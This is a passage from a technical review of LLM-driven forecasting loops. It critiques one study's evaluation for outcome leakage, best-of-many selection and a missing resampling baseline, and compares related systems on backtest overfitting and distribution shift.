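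Ahamed and colleagues report that models with higher scores from the judge also have a lower MASE. In the paper they call the quality of reasoning "a reliable driver of numerical performance", but in their summary for lay readers they describe better reasoning as "strongly associated" with better forecasts. The more cautious wording in the summary is better, because a judge that knows the future values will tend to give accurate forecasts higher marks for trend and seasonality. Part of the association is therefore built in, as it is for the verifier. More capable models may also be better at both explaining and forecasting without one causing the other, and Ahamed and colleagues acknowledge that general capability improves both.

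Even the association is weaker than this suggests. The table below averages the published results over the ten datasets, weighted equally. The models were given only the history and wrote an explanation before each forecast.

| Model | MASE | Domain knowledge | Trend and seasonality | Events | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.95 | 3.89 | 2.76 | 2.21 | 4.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.07 | 4.13 | 2.41 | 2.33 | 3.39 |
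| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.32 | 2.62 | 2.03 | 1.64 | 4.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.52 | 3.51 | 2.09 | 1.84 | 2.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.61 | 2.86 | 2.30 | 1.92 | 4.21 |

The two most accurate models also have the highest average scores, but this pattern does not hold among the other three. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations match or beat those of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four of the judge's criteria, yet its forecasts are less accurate, with a clearly higher MASE that is the worst of the five.

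The consistency scores also depend heavily on the model family. In their conference slides, Ahamed and colleagues conclude that models are good at converting their logic into numbers but poor at forecasting. This fits the Gemini models, which average more than 4 for consistency. The two Claude models are close to 3, which on the judge's scale means the direction matches the text but the size is off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless forecast more accurately than two of the three Gemini models. A forecast that closely follows a wrong explanation can be less accurate than one that departs from it.

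To check the judge for bias towards one model family, Ahamed and colleagues had a Claude model grade a subset of the same explanations. The two judges ranked them similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.842. This is good evidence that the scores do not depend much on which model does the grading, but weaker evidence that they measure the quality of reasoning. The grading prompt provides the actual future values, so if both judges had them, they could have agreed because they were looking at the same outcome.

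## Whether more rounds of feedback make forecasts more accurate

Ahamed and colleagues count a forecast as a success if its MASE is below 1. They report that forecasting with a plan raises the average success rate over the ten datasets to 56.6 per cent, from 40.2 per cent when the model forecasts directly from the history. The rate rises from 30.7 to 70.4 per cent on solar power and from 54.7 to 78.5 per cent on pasta sales. In their conference slides, they present the result under the heading "Reasoning Drives Accuracy". They credit the feedback in particular because the success rate on solar power grew with the number of rounds, from 39.1 per cent after one round to 70.4 per cent after three and 88.0 per cent after six.

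These gains are large, but the feedback may explain only part of them. Unlike in a direct forecast, the model in the loop also writes plans, looks up events in the forecast period and makes many attempts, and the program keeps the attempt that turned out best.

### One direct forecast against the best of many

The 56.6 per cent is the share of tasks for which the loop found an acceptable plan, averaged over the ten datasets. The higher figures for solar power and pasta sales are the same share for those datasets. A task counts as a success if any candidate from up to three rounds passed, whereas the direct forecaster had one attempt and was prompted not to reason.

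The loop also used the true future values to decide which candidates passed, so the comparison is in effect between one direct forecast and the best of up to fifteen candidates. Direct forecasting would have done much better on the same terms. If each direct forecast for solar power had an independent 30.7 per cent chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed 76.9 per cent of the time. The real figure for four attempts would be lower because some tasks are harder than others, but the loop used about ten candidates per solar task.

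The five Apple candidates have an average MASE of 0.96, and the best has a MASE of 0.106, so picking the best one cut the error by a factor of nine before the model had received any feedback. A real forecaster could not have picked it that way without knowing the outcome, but could have averaged the five forecasts. The error of an average forecast is never larger than the average of the individual errors, so averaging would have given a MASE of 0.96 or less. It would have been much less only if the five forecasts had erred in different directions.

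The loop's advantage probably comes from the extra information, the selection or the feedback, rather than from planning itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind all five agents, was also tested on the finished benchmark in the same way as other models, on tasks for which the loop had already found a passing plan. When it explained its forecast first, its average MASE was worse than that of its direct forecasts on eight of the ten datasets, rising from 1.11 to 1.30 on solar power and from 1.54 to 2.85 on electricity. Only car parts and pasta sales improved. These explanations came from a single call without a web search, so they are not quite the same as the loop's plans.

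Even with the choice made in hindsight, the feedback loop did not surpass the time-series foundation models TimesFM and Chronos. Ahamed and colleagues describe such models as an upper bound on the success rate, although these two forecast from the numbers alone, without a verifier.

### What retrying without feedback would achieve

The steady rise in the success rate on solar power does not rule out chance, although Ahamed and colleagues argue that it does. They write that the rate would "oscillate or plateau early" if the model were merely guessing. But they describe the rate as cumulative, so a task stays solved once any round has solved it, and the rate cannot fall. Guessing would also make it rise steadily, because each round gives the model another chance to solve the remaining tasks.

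A better test is to calculate how fast the rate would rise through resampling, that is, if each round were a new attempt without any feedback. Suppose every solar task has the same chance $p$ of passing in each round. The share that has passed after $k$ rounds is then

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.391$, the observed rate for one round, this gives 77.4 per cent after three rounds and 94.9 per cent after six. The loop reached 70.4 and 88.0 per cent, so it did worse than this simple form of resampling.

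The feedback may still have helped, because solar tasks vary in difficulty. The easy ones tend to pass in the first round, leaving the hard ones for later, so resampling progresses more slowly than the formula predicts, by an amount that depends on how much the tasks vary. The table compares the loop with three versions of resampling, all of which start at about 39 per cent.

| Share of solar tasks passed | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds | Six rounds |
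|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with feedback | 39.1% | about 58.8% | 70.4% | 88.0% |
| Resampling, all tasks equally hard | 39.1% | 62.9% | 77.4% | 94.9% |
| Resampling, half the tasks pass 58% of the time and half 20% | 39.0% | 59.2% | 70.7% | 86.6% |
| Resampling, half the tasks pass 70% of the time and half 8% | 39.0% | 53.2% | 59.7% | 69.6% |

The loop's figure for two rounds is inferred from the number of candidates. The loop produced 2,770 candidates for solar power, or 554 rounds of five candidates each. All 274 tasks had a first round. If 107 of them (39.1 per cent) passed, the other 167 had a second round, and the remaining 113 rounds must have been third rounds. By this estimate, the pass rate fell from 39 per cent in the first round to 32 per cent of the remaining tasks in the second and 28 per cent of those still left in the third.

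The published figures don't show whether the feedback improved accuracy, because they are consistent with both a moderate and a wider spread of difficulty. If the spread is moderate, resampling alone comes within two percentage points of the loop's results, so the feedback may have contributed nothing. If the spread is wider, resampling alone would have reached only 69.6 per cent after six rounds, and the feedback might account for the other 18 points.

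The graph's caption, "each loop represents independent run starting from scratch", adds to the confusion. If it means that every round started without the previous round's advice, the graph shows the results of resampling and contains no evidence about feedback. It could also mean that the team ran the whole procedure separately with a limit of one round, two rounds and so on. Those runs would include feedback, but the comparison with resampling would still be missing. The caption also includes the claim that the feedback "systematically corrects reasoning errors", which fits only the second reading.

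Ahamed and colleagues also calculate a rescue rate, the share of tasks with a failed first forecast that later reached a MASE below 1. It ranges from about 6.5 to 52.4 per cent across datasets. The rate, which they take as a sign of the feedback's "critical role", is only an upper limit on the feedback's contribution, because it includes the tasks that a new attempt without advice would have rescued. In the version of resampling that matches the loop's results, 52 per cent of the failed solar tasks pass by the third round.

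This limit is low for some datasets. The candidate counts suggest that the 6.5 per cent is for the car parts dataset, where about 64 per cent of the tasks passed in the first round and two more rounds added very little. If the tasks had been equally hard, about 87 per cent of those that failed would have passed in the two extra rounds through resampling alone. The dataset must therefore include many tasks that the model could hardly ever solve, even with feedback.

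### Improvement by selection

Two other graphs seem to show forecasts improving from round to round. One plots the average MASE over three rounds, but only for tasks whose forecast was better in the third round than in the first. The average falls each time, which Ahamed and colleagues take as confirmation of "systematic error correction". But any set of tasks chosen because their forecasts improved will show an improvement, even if the results are random.

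Imagine that a task's three rounds have MASE values of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 in random order. There are six possible orders, and in three of them the last value is lower than the first:

| Order | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Average | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The average falls in a straight line, although nothing was learned between rounds. The other three orders would show an equally steady decline in accuracy, but the graph's selection rule excludes them. Averaging over all the tasks that went through three rounds would be a fairer test.

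The other graph plots each task's first MASE against its final one, and most tasks that needed several rounds ended with a lower error. The stopping rule explains much of this improvement. A task leaves the loop when its MASE drops below 1, so a task that failed on its MASE and passed later must have improved. On solar power, 86 of the 167 tasks that needed another round eventually passed. The other 81 failed three times, and by chance alone the last attempt would be better than the first in about half of them. Roughly three quarters of the 167 tasks would therefore show an improvement even if the feedback didn't help.

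Neither graph can show how often the verifier's advice would have made a good forecast worse, because the loop never revises a forecast that has already passed. Someone forecasting next week's electricity demand would not know which forecasts were good enough to leave alone.

### Knowledge of the forecast period

The loop's web searches of the forecast period gave it another advantage over direct forecasts. The plan for Amazon shares in July 2010 predicted that the price would fall to the low $5.30s despite "strong revenue growth" in the company's quarterly report, and that trading volume would be 2.5 to 3 times the previous day's. Someone who knew only that a report was due on 22 July could have expected a volatile day, but not that the price would fall on good news.

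Ahamed and colleagues contrast this plan with a forecast by Gemini 3 Pro that the price would stay stable. They attribute the difference "entirely" to the quality of the reasoning and criticise Gemini 3 Pro for failing to retrieve the date of the report. But in that test Gemini 3 Pro had only the price history and no search tool, so the example mainly shows the value of access to the news.

Such information is most likely to enter through the fact check, which, unlike the event search, is not limited to names and dates. For example, an article from 23 July can confirm a draft's assumption that the share price will fall after the report. The check does not always find such confirmation, and it labelled several predictions in the Apple draft unverifiable.

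In the published pseudocode, both searches run again in every round. Each later round is therefore another chance to find out what happened, so forecasts of share prices could improve with each round even if the feedback were worthless. This explanation is less plausible for the solar results, because the plant was simulated and no newspaper reported its daily output, although a search could still find the weather.

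Ahamed and colleagues reply that, in their ablation on 100 tasks, knowledge of future events barely changed the tested models' average MASE (from 1.78 to 1.76) or the judge's average score for their explanations (from 3.08 to 3.11). They conclude that the tested models fall short of the references because they reason poorly, not because they lack information.

The ablation is good evidence that a list of events is not enough to produce accurate forecasts. But the Amazon plan contained the opening price after the report, which no list of events would include, and a large effect on a few tasks could be hard to see in an average over 100.

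Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the references and took the test, so poor reasoning is not a convincing explanation either. The loop gave the model more information, more attempts and some advice, then kept the attempts that proved accurate when compared with the actual outcome. If knowing the events adds as little as the ablation suggests, this selection becomes a more likely source of the gain.

### Feedback and fresh attempts in other fields

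Researchers in other fields have compared feedback with resampling. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) tested GPT-4 on arithmetic puzzles, colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match, and planning how to stack blocks. An ordinary program can check answers to all three with certainty. When GPT-4 criticised its own answers over as many as 15 rounds, its performance fell on most tasks, partly because it often rejected correct answers. Performance rose substantially when the program checked the answers instead.

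Most of the gain, and in some cases all of it, remained when GPT-4 received no criticism and was sent the original question repeatedly until the program accepted an answer. The reliable check mattered far more than the content of the feedback. The forecasting loop uses the MASE as a similarly reliable check, so its success could have the same cause.

GPT-4 is an old model, but experiments from 2026 on smaller models point to the same conclusion. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, borrowed the idea of a placebo from medicine. Three models wrote short programs for 378 tasks and had up to eight further attempts at each task they failed. Some attempts started afresh from the original task. In others, the model saw its failed program with either a bare notice that it was wrong, the test results, or the test results and an instruction to diagnose the fault in words first. The table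 gives the share of tasks solved for each model size, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Model size | Fresh attempt | Bare notice | Test results | Test results and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Giving the models test results never worked significantly better than giving them the bare notice. A fresh attempt did best for the two smaller models, and the differences for the largest were too small to matter. The test results seemed to raise the smallest model's success rate by 12.2 points compared with no retry, but lowered it by 6.1 points compared with fresh attempts. Ahamed and colleagues made only the comparison with no retry, which is more favorable to feedback.

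Verma attributes the harm to anchoring. After seeing its failed program, a model wrote an almost identical one in 33 to 68 per cent of retries, compared with 2 to 14 per cent when it started afresh. Anchoring may affect the forecasting loop less, because the prompt for a new draft contains the advice but not the failed plan. This protection weakens as the advice describes the old plan more closely.

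A fair comparison should hold computation equal as well as the number of attempts, because criticism also takes computation. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, counted every token that models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters generated on mathematics problems. Given the same number of tokens, asking the question several times and taking the most common answer beat rewriting the answer after self-criticism, by 3.6 to 10.1 points for the largest model. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Its closest equivalent in forecasting is averaging several forecasts, which would be a good baseline for any feedback loop.

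More capable models seem to benefit more from feedback. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared five attempts at repairing a program, using its error messages, with five independent attempts. For the three stronger models, repair was at least as good as independent attempts and used fewer tokens, but it was worse for a model with 8 billion parameters. In *FinLFQA* (2025), a benchmark of financial questions with long answers, comments from a model with 70 billion parameters helped a model with 3 billion but not one with 1 billion. All the models got worse when they relied on their own comments.

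However, even a stronger model does not necessarily do better with revision than with independent attempts. *InteractBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than those in the placebo experiment, on programming problems that require the program to request hidden information. The model solved 70.5 per cent of the problems with five independent attempts and 67.7 per cent with five rounds of revision. Revision did reduce compilation and formatting errors. Feedback might similarly help correct forecasts that contain negative sales figures or leave out a holiday mentioned in the plan.

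Specific feedback can also improve results. In *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (2026), models wrote more correct database queries when feedback located and classified the error than when it was coarse. One model's share of correct queries rose from 72.4 to 89.5 per cent within three rounds. Rounds beyond the third or fourth added little and could make weaker models less accurate.

Size also matters when a model learns from its own feedback. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma models solve logic puzzles, criticise their solutions and revise them. They then trained each model to prefer the solutions it had judged correct. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 52.8 per cent on new puzzles, close to the 53.6 per cent it scored when the training used the true answers. The 4-billion-parameter model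 scored only 42.2 per cent when trained on its own judgements, against 53.3 per cent with the true answers.

This is the most encouraging result for self-criticism, but it measures single answers after training, not forecasts revised during use. The puzzles also contain everything needed to find the solution, so a sufficiently capable model can check its own work, whereas it can't check a sales forecast against a history that doesn't include next month's sales. A programmer can see from a failed test which input produced which wrong result, but the forecasting loop's advice is based on only a single error figure. The loop's feedback will probably be less useful than feedback on code.

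### The missing comparison

An experiment like Verma's could show whether the advice in the forecasting loop has any effect. It would take the tasks that failed in the first round and continue each of them in four separate versions, all with the same model and the same number of new candidates:

- **Real feedback:** the drafting agent receives the advice written for its own failed attempt.
- **Shuffled feedback:** it receives advice written for another task in the same dataset.
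- **Score only:** it receives the MASE and the verifier's score, without any advice.
- **No feedback:** it receives the original prompt again.

If real feedback did no better than no feedback, the gain from extra rounds would be due to resampling. If it did better than no feedback but no better than the score alone, the written advice would add nothing. Shuffled feedback tests whether any specific-sounding instruction helps, perhaps by making the new plans more varied. But shuffled feedback could also do harm, for example by leading the model to account for a heatwave that never happened. Real feedback would therefore have to beat both shuffled feedback and no feedback to show that its content helps.

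Every version should run for the full number of rounds, because stopping after a success would give some versions more candidates than others. Both web searches should exclude pages published after the start of the forecast period. The results should cover all tasks, including those where the forecasts got worse, and report the average MASE of all candidates and the MASE of the best one. The average would show whether feedback improves the forecasts themselves or only makes a lucky one more likely.

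A round costs a little over $2, since a task costs $4.53 and takes about 2.1 rounds on average. Running two more rounds in all four versions on the 167 solar tasks that failed in the first round would therefore cost about $2,900. With so few tasks, success rates would have to differ by about 11 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance, or somewhat less if the analysis compares the versions task by task. With a thousand failed tasks from several datasets, a difference of between 4 and 5 points would be enough. That would cost about $17,000, well under half the estimated cost of the original run.

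## Learning from errors on past data before forecasting

Several recent loops need only a backtest score, which the grid operator could compute on Sunday evening, whereas the loop of Ahamed and colleagues chose its plans by their error against the true future. In the recent loops, a language model forecasts old stretches of a series, compares its forecasts with what happened and writes down what to do differently. The operator then applies those lessons to the new week. Depending on the system, the lessons are a few instructions in a prompt, a long guidance text or a program.

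A good backtest score does not show that the lessons will work on future data, because the model wrote them to improve that score. Testing whether they will work requires data that was not used to write or choose them.

### Lessons written into a prompt

Jalori, Verma and Arık (2025), in *FLAIRR-TS*, built a loop from a forecaster, a refiner and a search for similar past data. Each round has four steps:

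1. A program finds the two segments of the training data that correlate most strongly with the recent history. It adds them to the prompt, along with the values that followed each one.
2. The forecaster, a language model, predicts three sample windows.
3. The refiner, also a language model, receives the prompts, the forecasts, the true values and the MAE of the batch. It looks for systematic errors, such as forecasts that are too high or react too late, and writes down lessons.
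4. Another prompt condenses the lessons into at most three instructions for the forecaster.

The refiner gets much more information than the model that wrote the advice for Ahamed and colleagues, which received only one error figure for the whole horizon. If the forecaster keeps missing sudden spikes, the refiner can detect this from the values and instruct the forecaster to give more weight to recent volatility.

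The loop runs for at most five rounds and stops early if the error falls by less than 5 per cent. In the published pseudocode, an early stop returns the latest prompt, not the best one. The loop also stops if the error rises, so it can return a worse prompt than one it already had.

Jalori and colleagues don't make clear whether the windows used for refining are separate from the test windows. The pseudocode scores each forecast against "recent ground truth", which suggests a backtest, but this stretch comes directly after the history and is as long as the forecast horizon, so it could be the window to be forecast. The list of settings includes "validation samples", which suggests separate data, but they describe no such split and mention a small hold-out set for checking the refiner's feedback only as future work. For influenza and weather, the test data came from after the language model's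 training, so the model could not have memorised the outcomes. The refiner could still have seen them, however, so the results could be outcome-based.

The published tables cover 12 combinations of dataset and horizon, drawn from transformer temperatures, road traffic, influenza cases and Chicago weather. FLAIRR-TS had a lower MAE than LSTPrompt, an earlier prompting method, in all but the longest horizons for transformer temperatures and traffic. For weather 24 hours ahead, its error was 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 0.17 for LSTPrompt. When the team edited the loop's best prompts by hand, the results were slightly better in all 12 combinations. The comparison with conventional neural networks is less informative because their errors on the weather data were between 1.1 and 2.0 standard deviations, worse than the error of about 0.8 that would typically result from forecasting the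 long-run average every hour.

In an ablation on one of the transformer datasets, retrieval and refinement each lowered the error of a simple prompt, and using both lowered it most. This held for all three language models tested. But refinement lets the system try up to five prompts, and the ablation doesn't test five prompts written without feedback, so resampling could explain part of the gain, as with the loop of Ahamed and colleagues.

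### Rewriting the text that comes with the data

The separation is clearer in *TimeXL* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which used 60 per cent of its data for training, 20 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for testing. Its loop revises the weather reports, news or health summaries that accompany a series. Most of its tasks are to predict a category instead of a number, such as whether it will rain in New York in the next 24 hours.

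A neural network, the encoder, makes one prediction from the series and the text. A language model makes another from the text and similar training cases, and the system combines the two. A second language model then compares predictions with outcomes and writes a report on which phrases led to right and wrong predictions. A third rewrites every text according to this report, and the encoder trains again on the new texts. After several rounds, the system uses the report that worked best on the validation data to rewrite the test texts, whose outcomes it has not seen.

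In one test case, the original weather report led to a wrong forecast of no rain. The rewritten report put less emphasis on stable temperatures and more on humidity and wind, which pointed to rain. Across the whole rain task, the system reached an AUC of 0.808, against 0.742 for the best rival. (The AUC is the probability that the model rates a random rainy case as more likely to have rain than a random dry one.) When predicting the direction of raw-material prices, the system had an AUC of 0.797, lower than a rival's 0.812.

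Jiang and colleagues also tested numerical price forecasts. The root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 4.344 with the original texts, then 4.224, 4.161 and 4.174 after one, two and three rounds of feedback. The error after the second round was 4.2 per cent lower than with the original texts, and about two thirds of that reduction came in the first round. Even with the original texts, before any feedback, the system was more accurate than the best rival, which had an error of 4.456.

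### Evolving a guidance text

*Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (Mombaerts, Taws and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, 2026) measures how much such a loop's apparent progress exceeds its real progress. The data are weekly Google search interest for about 120 topics, daily rates for 10 currencies and daily prices for about 60 commodities. Each window has 96 past values, news from before the forecast date and 12 values to forecast.

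The lessons are a guidance text of up to 1,000 words in the prompt of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta. In each round, Llama forecasts 16 training windows. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5, then reads the histories, news, forecasts and outcomes and rewrites the guidance. If the new text beats the old one, the loop scores it on a fixed selection set and keeps it if it is the best version for at least one window. The first test is easy to pass because, according to the description of the method, it uses the same 16 windows whose outcomes Claude has just read. The paper's introduction, however, refers to fresh windows.

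The team kept two further sets of data out of the loop. They used the first, called the monitor, to track progress but never to make decisions. The second is a final test of 249 windows from September 2025 to March 2026, a period after the training data of all the forecasting models ended. The table gives the geometric mean of the MASE on this test.

| Forecaster | All | Commodities | Currencies | Search interest |
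|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 with guidance | 0.776 | 0.399 | 0.864 | 1.422 |
| Guidance compiled into code | 0.807 | 0.608 | 0.845 | 1.042 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 0.898 | 0.654 | 0.853 | 1.259 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.939 | 0.711 | 0.911 | 1.256 |
| Llama 3.3 without guidance | 1.043 | 0.802 | 1.178 | 1.274 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.115 | 0.816 | 1.244 | 1.437 |

The guidance lowered Llama's error by about a quarter and put it ahead of the time-series foundation models, although those models were not given the holidays and related series that Llama was. This is good evidence that written lessons can carry over to new data. The exception was search interest, where the guidance made forecasts worse.

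Gains were two to three times as large on the data that the loop consulted as on the monitor. Almost all of the real gain came from the first rewrite, and the 8 to 13 later attempts in each experiment at best matched it. Without a monitor, the loop would have appeared to keep improving.

The main warning in the winning text is against "inventing trends". For daily prices, it instructs Llama to start from a mix of the last value and the average of the last five values, then add at most a quarter of the recent slope. Llama may adjust the forecast for news only if the news reports a dated, quantified event within the forecast period, and then by only half the expected effect. Much of this is standard advice for prices that move almost at random. Mombaerts and colleagues report no test of guidance that Claude wrote without seeing any errors, so part of the gain may come from the stronger model's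 prior knowledge.

Because the score was the average error, the loop also taught Llama to ignore most of the news. Removing the news from the prompt lowered the guided model's MASE from 0.776 to 0.761 but raised the unguided model's from 1.043 to 1.162. The guided model's drop is too small to mean much, since repeating the whole procedure with different random choices gave a MASE of 0.741.

In an extension, the guidance could be up to 6,000 words long and include formulas. Claude Opus 4.6 turned it into a program that could call TabPFN-TS-3, and a language model then accepted or adjusted the program's forecast. The solar plan had left most of the 96 values open. Compiling the guidance solves this problem because a program produces the same numbers every time. It also makes errors easier to trace. Claude Opus 5 found that a formula for search interest counted the season twice, and the corrected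 version had the best result on those series, 1.042. The later rounds did help here, perhaps because a program has more parts to fix than a short text. The overall score of 0.807 was not significantly different from that of the written guidance.

### Six revisions of a COVID forecast

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRSI*, let a coding agent write a program around TimesFM 3.0, whose parameters stay fixed. The program can transform the history, add information such as the day of the week, or correct the model's forecast. In each of six rounds, the agent writes a revision and the system tests it on older windows, the adaptation data. The agent sees the errors for each window and decides what to change. The system scores all the revisions on later windows, the selection data, only after the last round, and then chooses which to use.

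One task was to forecast reported COVID cases 30 days ahead. The table gives the MASE of each revision, with the lowest value in each column in bold.

| Revision | Adaptation data | Selection data |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM alone | 3.9173 | 5.0403 |
| 1. Forecast the logarithm of the values | 4.1816 | 4.2079 |
| 2. Blend in a trend that flattens out | 2.9624 | 3.8822 |
| 3. Handle repeated values at the end of the history | 2.7920 | 4.1122 |
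| 4. Use a shorter history | 2.7604 | 4.1589 |
| 5. Flatten growth according to how long it has lasted | **2.7252** | 4.1114 |
| 6. Flatten growth less and change the blend | 2.8398 | **3.7878** |

After the first revision raised the adaptation error, the agent inspected the forecasts and found that they continued upward trends too far. Revision 2 corrected this and improved both scores. Revisions 3 to 5 each lowered the adaptation error further, but all three did worse than revision 2 on the selection data. The agent was overfitting by adjusting the program to details of the older windows that did not recur in the later ones. Someone with only the adaptation score would have chosen revision 5, but revision 6 scored best on the selection data, even though it looked like a step backwards to the agent.

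On the test data, from nine countries with five 30-day windows each, the MASE fell from 3.1385 with TimesFM alone to 2.8901 with TimeRSI, a reduction of 7.91 per cent. Revision 6 had reduced the error by 27.5 per cent on the adaptation data and 24.9 per cent on the selection data. Luck in choosing the revision can't explain most of the difference between the selection and test results, because even the worst of the six revisions reduced the selection error by 16.5 per cent. The mistake that the agent had corrected was probably less common in the test period, when TimesFM's error was also much lower.

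Liu and colleagues do not report how revisions 2 and 5 did on the test data, so the benefit of choosing revision 6 is unknown. The agent's language model dates from 2026, so its training data probably include accounts of how the COVID waves ended, which may have led the agent to flatten the growth.

In another task, forecasting free parking spaces, revision 6 was best on the adaptation data and revision 4 on the selection data. The choice between them hardly mattered, since their selection scores were 0.6021 and 0.6010. On average, errors were modestly lower than with TimesFM alone, by 1.5 per cent on one benchmark of 98 tasks and 4.5 per cent on another of 100.

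Liu and colleagues also ran a comparison similar to the one Ahamed and colleagues lack for their loop. They had the agent propose the same number of programs without seeing any errors, then selected among them. On the first benchmark, this gave a normalised MASE of 0.650, compared with 0.640 for TimesFM alone and 0.630 for the loop with feedback. This is the best evidence so far that feedback on past errors can beat fresh attempts in forecasting.

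The comparison between the versions with and without feedback is not conclusive, because a good selection procedure should rarely do worse than TimesFM alone. The full system always keeps TimesFM alone as an option, but the description of the version without feedback does not mention this option. If that version lacked it, the comparison measures more than the effect of feedback. The feedback also includes execution logs, so some of the benefit may come from repairing faulty code.

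### Why separate selection data help

A backtest score combines a program's real accuracy with luck. Suppose six programs are equally good, with a true MASE of 1.0, and chance typically moves each backtest score up or down by 0.1. The best of the six scores will average about 0.87. With 120 such programs, the best will average about 0.74. On new data, the program with the best score still has an expected MASE of 1.0.

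Xue (2026), in *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting*, gives the approximate size of this bias as

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln M}{T_{\text{eff}}}}$$

where $M$ is the number of candidates, $\sigma$ is the spread of the errors between windows and $T_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of effectively independent windows. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks as windows are added. But neighbouring windows often share the same conditions, so a hundred of them may contain only as much information as ten independent ones. The formula overstates the bias somewhat when there are few candidates.

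Selection data help because a program that was lucky on the adaptation windows is no more likely than any other to be lucky on different ones. Choosing the program with the best score on the selection data introduces a new, usually smaller bias, so an unbiased estimate of the error requires a third set. *AQuA* (2026), a system in which language models search for trading signals, therefore reserves data from 2021 to 2025 for a final test and gives the search no access to them.

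The lowest score among many proposals is partly due to luck, even when the proposals are informed. *MadEvolve* (2026), which also concerns trading, raises the possible objection that trying random variants is no better than running many regressions and keeping the best, but a language model's proposals draw on knowledge of finance. Informed proposals may well be more accurate, but when Claude Opus 5 made informed proposals for the guidance text, the loop still overstated their benefit by a factor of two to three.

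Learning from past errors improved forecasts only slightly in *Nexus* (Das, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which separated past data more strictly. It used some windows to correct the instructions, more recent windows to choose among them and others for a final check. The system combines a numerical forecast with two that a language model makes from news and other text. On weather data, most of the improvement came from averaging the three forecasts, which needs no feedback. The best single forecast had an MAE of 2.487 °C, and a plain average of all three had 2.057 °C. Correcting the instructions and weighting the forecasts based on past errors lowered this only to 1.970 °C. In the other domains, these steps reduced the average percentage error by less than 2 per cent.

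### When the past stops being a guide

Testing lessons on selection data helps avoid choosing one that worked only by luck, but those data also come from the past. If the process that generates the series changes, the wrong lesson can score best on every window before the change.

Xue illustrates this with German electricity prices. From 2012 to 2014, the price at the same hour on the previous day was a good guide, with a correlation of 0.703. By 2015 to 2017, growth in wind and solar power had reduced this correlation to 0.511. Throughout, however, changes in price tracked changes in the demand not met by wind and solar, with a correlation between 0.76 and 0.81. A rule based on the previous day's price could do well in any backtest on data from before 2015, and no held-out window from those years could show that the rule would soon become less reliable.

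In an experiment with artificial data, Xue ranked 96 model configurations by their error before such a change. The ranking had almost no relation to their error afterwards, with a correlation of 0.08. The top-ranked configuration's mean squared error rose from 0.0375 to 0.633, while that of a configuration with a slightly higher initial error, 0.0446, rose only to 0.262. Searching for rules can still help, as it did on the German prices, where the best of 120 rules had about half the error of a standard neural network even after the change.

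One remedy is to check whether the current inputs still resemble the training data, which can be done without knowing the outcomes. When they don't, Xue's model drops the corrections it learned from recent patterns and relies on the relation between price and leftover demand. The check flagged 0.5 per cent of the German windows before the change and 98.4 per cent after it, and it reduced the error after the change from 0.424 to 0.178. But someone has to know in advance which relation will last. The check would also miss a change that leaves the inputs looking normal, such as households using more electricity in the same weather.

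Otherwise, the system can only learn from the first outcomes after the change. The Amazon team's guidance, written from 2024 data, failed on search interest in 2025 and 2026. Four more rounds on recent outcomes fixed this but made the other forecasts slightly worse. Using the revised guidance only for search interest lowered the overall MASE from 0.776 to 0.760. This figure is weaker evidence than the original result because the team already knew from the same test which domain had failed.

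A small experiment in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) shows the delay before recorded errors become useful. After each week, the system recorded how a company's actual demand compared with a numerical forecast. Demand was 2.5 per cent higher than forecast in the first week and 18.1 per cent higher in the second, so the first week's record was of little use in the second, when the MAE was 176 with the record and 172 without it. By the third week, the record showed that the forecast was falling further below demand, and using it cut the MAE from 93 to 60. Two weeks of one series cannot establish how large the benefit is, and the benefit would have disappeared if demand had returned to normal in the third week.

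Looking up similar cases has the same problem. *MemCast* (2026) stores forecasting experience from the training data for later use, and FLAIRR-TS retrieves similar segments of the series, but if the process behind the series has changed, the most similar cases may come from the old one. Xu and colleagues report that this kind of retrieval becomes less reliable under such changes. They recommend that benchmarks measure how long a system takes to detect a break, how large its errors are afterwards and how well it recovers.

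## Judging a forecast before the outcome is known

When the process behind a series changes, past errors can be misleading, but the grid operator can still check whether the new forecast fits its plan and the news. A language model could do this for thousands of forecasts every night. Unlike the verifier of Ahamed and colleagues, which received the MASE, it would have to judge the forecasts without knowing their errors. Its usefulness depends on whether the forecasts that look wrong are less accurate, and on whether the model can also pick the best of several that all look reasonable.

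### Finding planted errors on a plot

Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Forecast Critic*, tested whether language models can spot obviously bad forecasts. They show the model a plot with the history in black and the forecast in blue. According to the prompt, a reasonable forecast should generally follow the direction of the history and repeat any seasonal pattern. The model justifies its decision in a sentence or two, then answers "reasonable" or "unreasonable".

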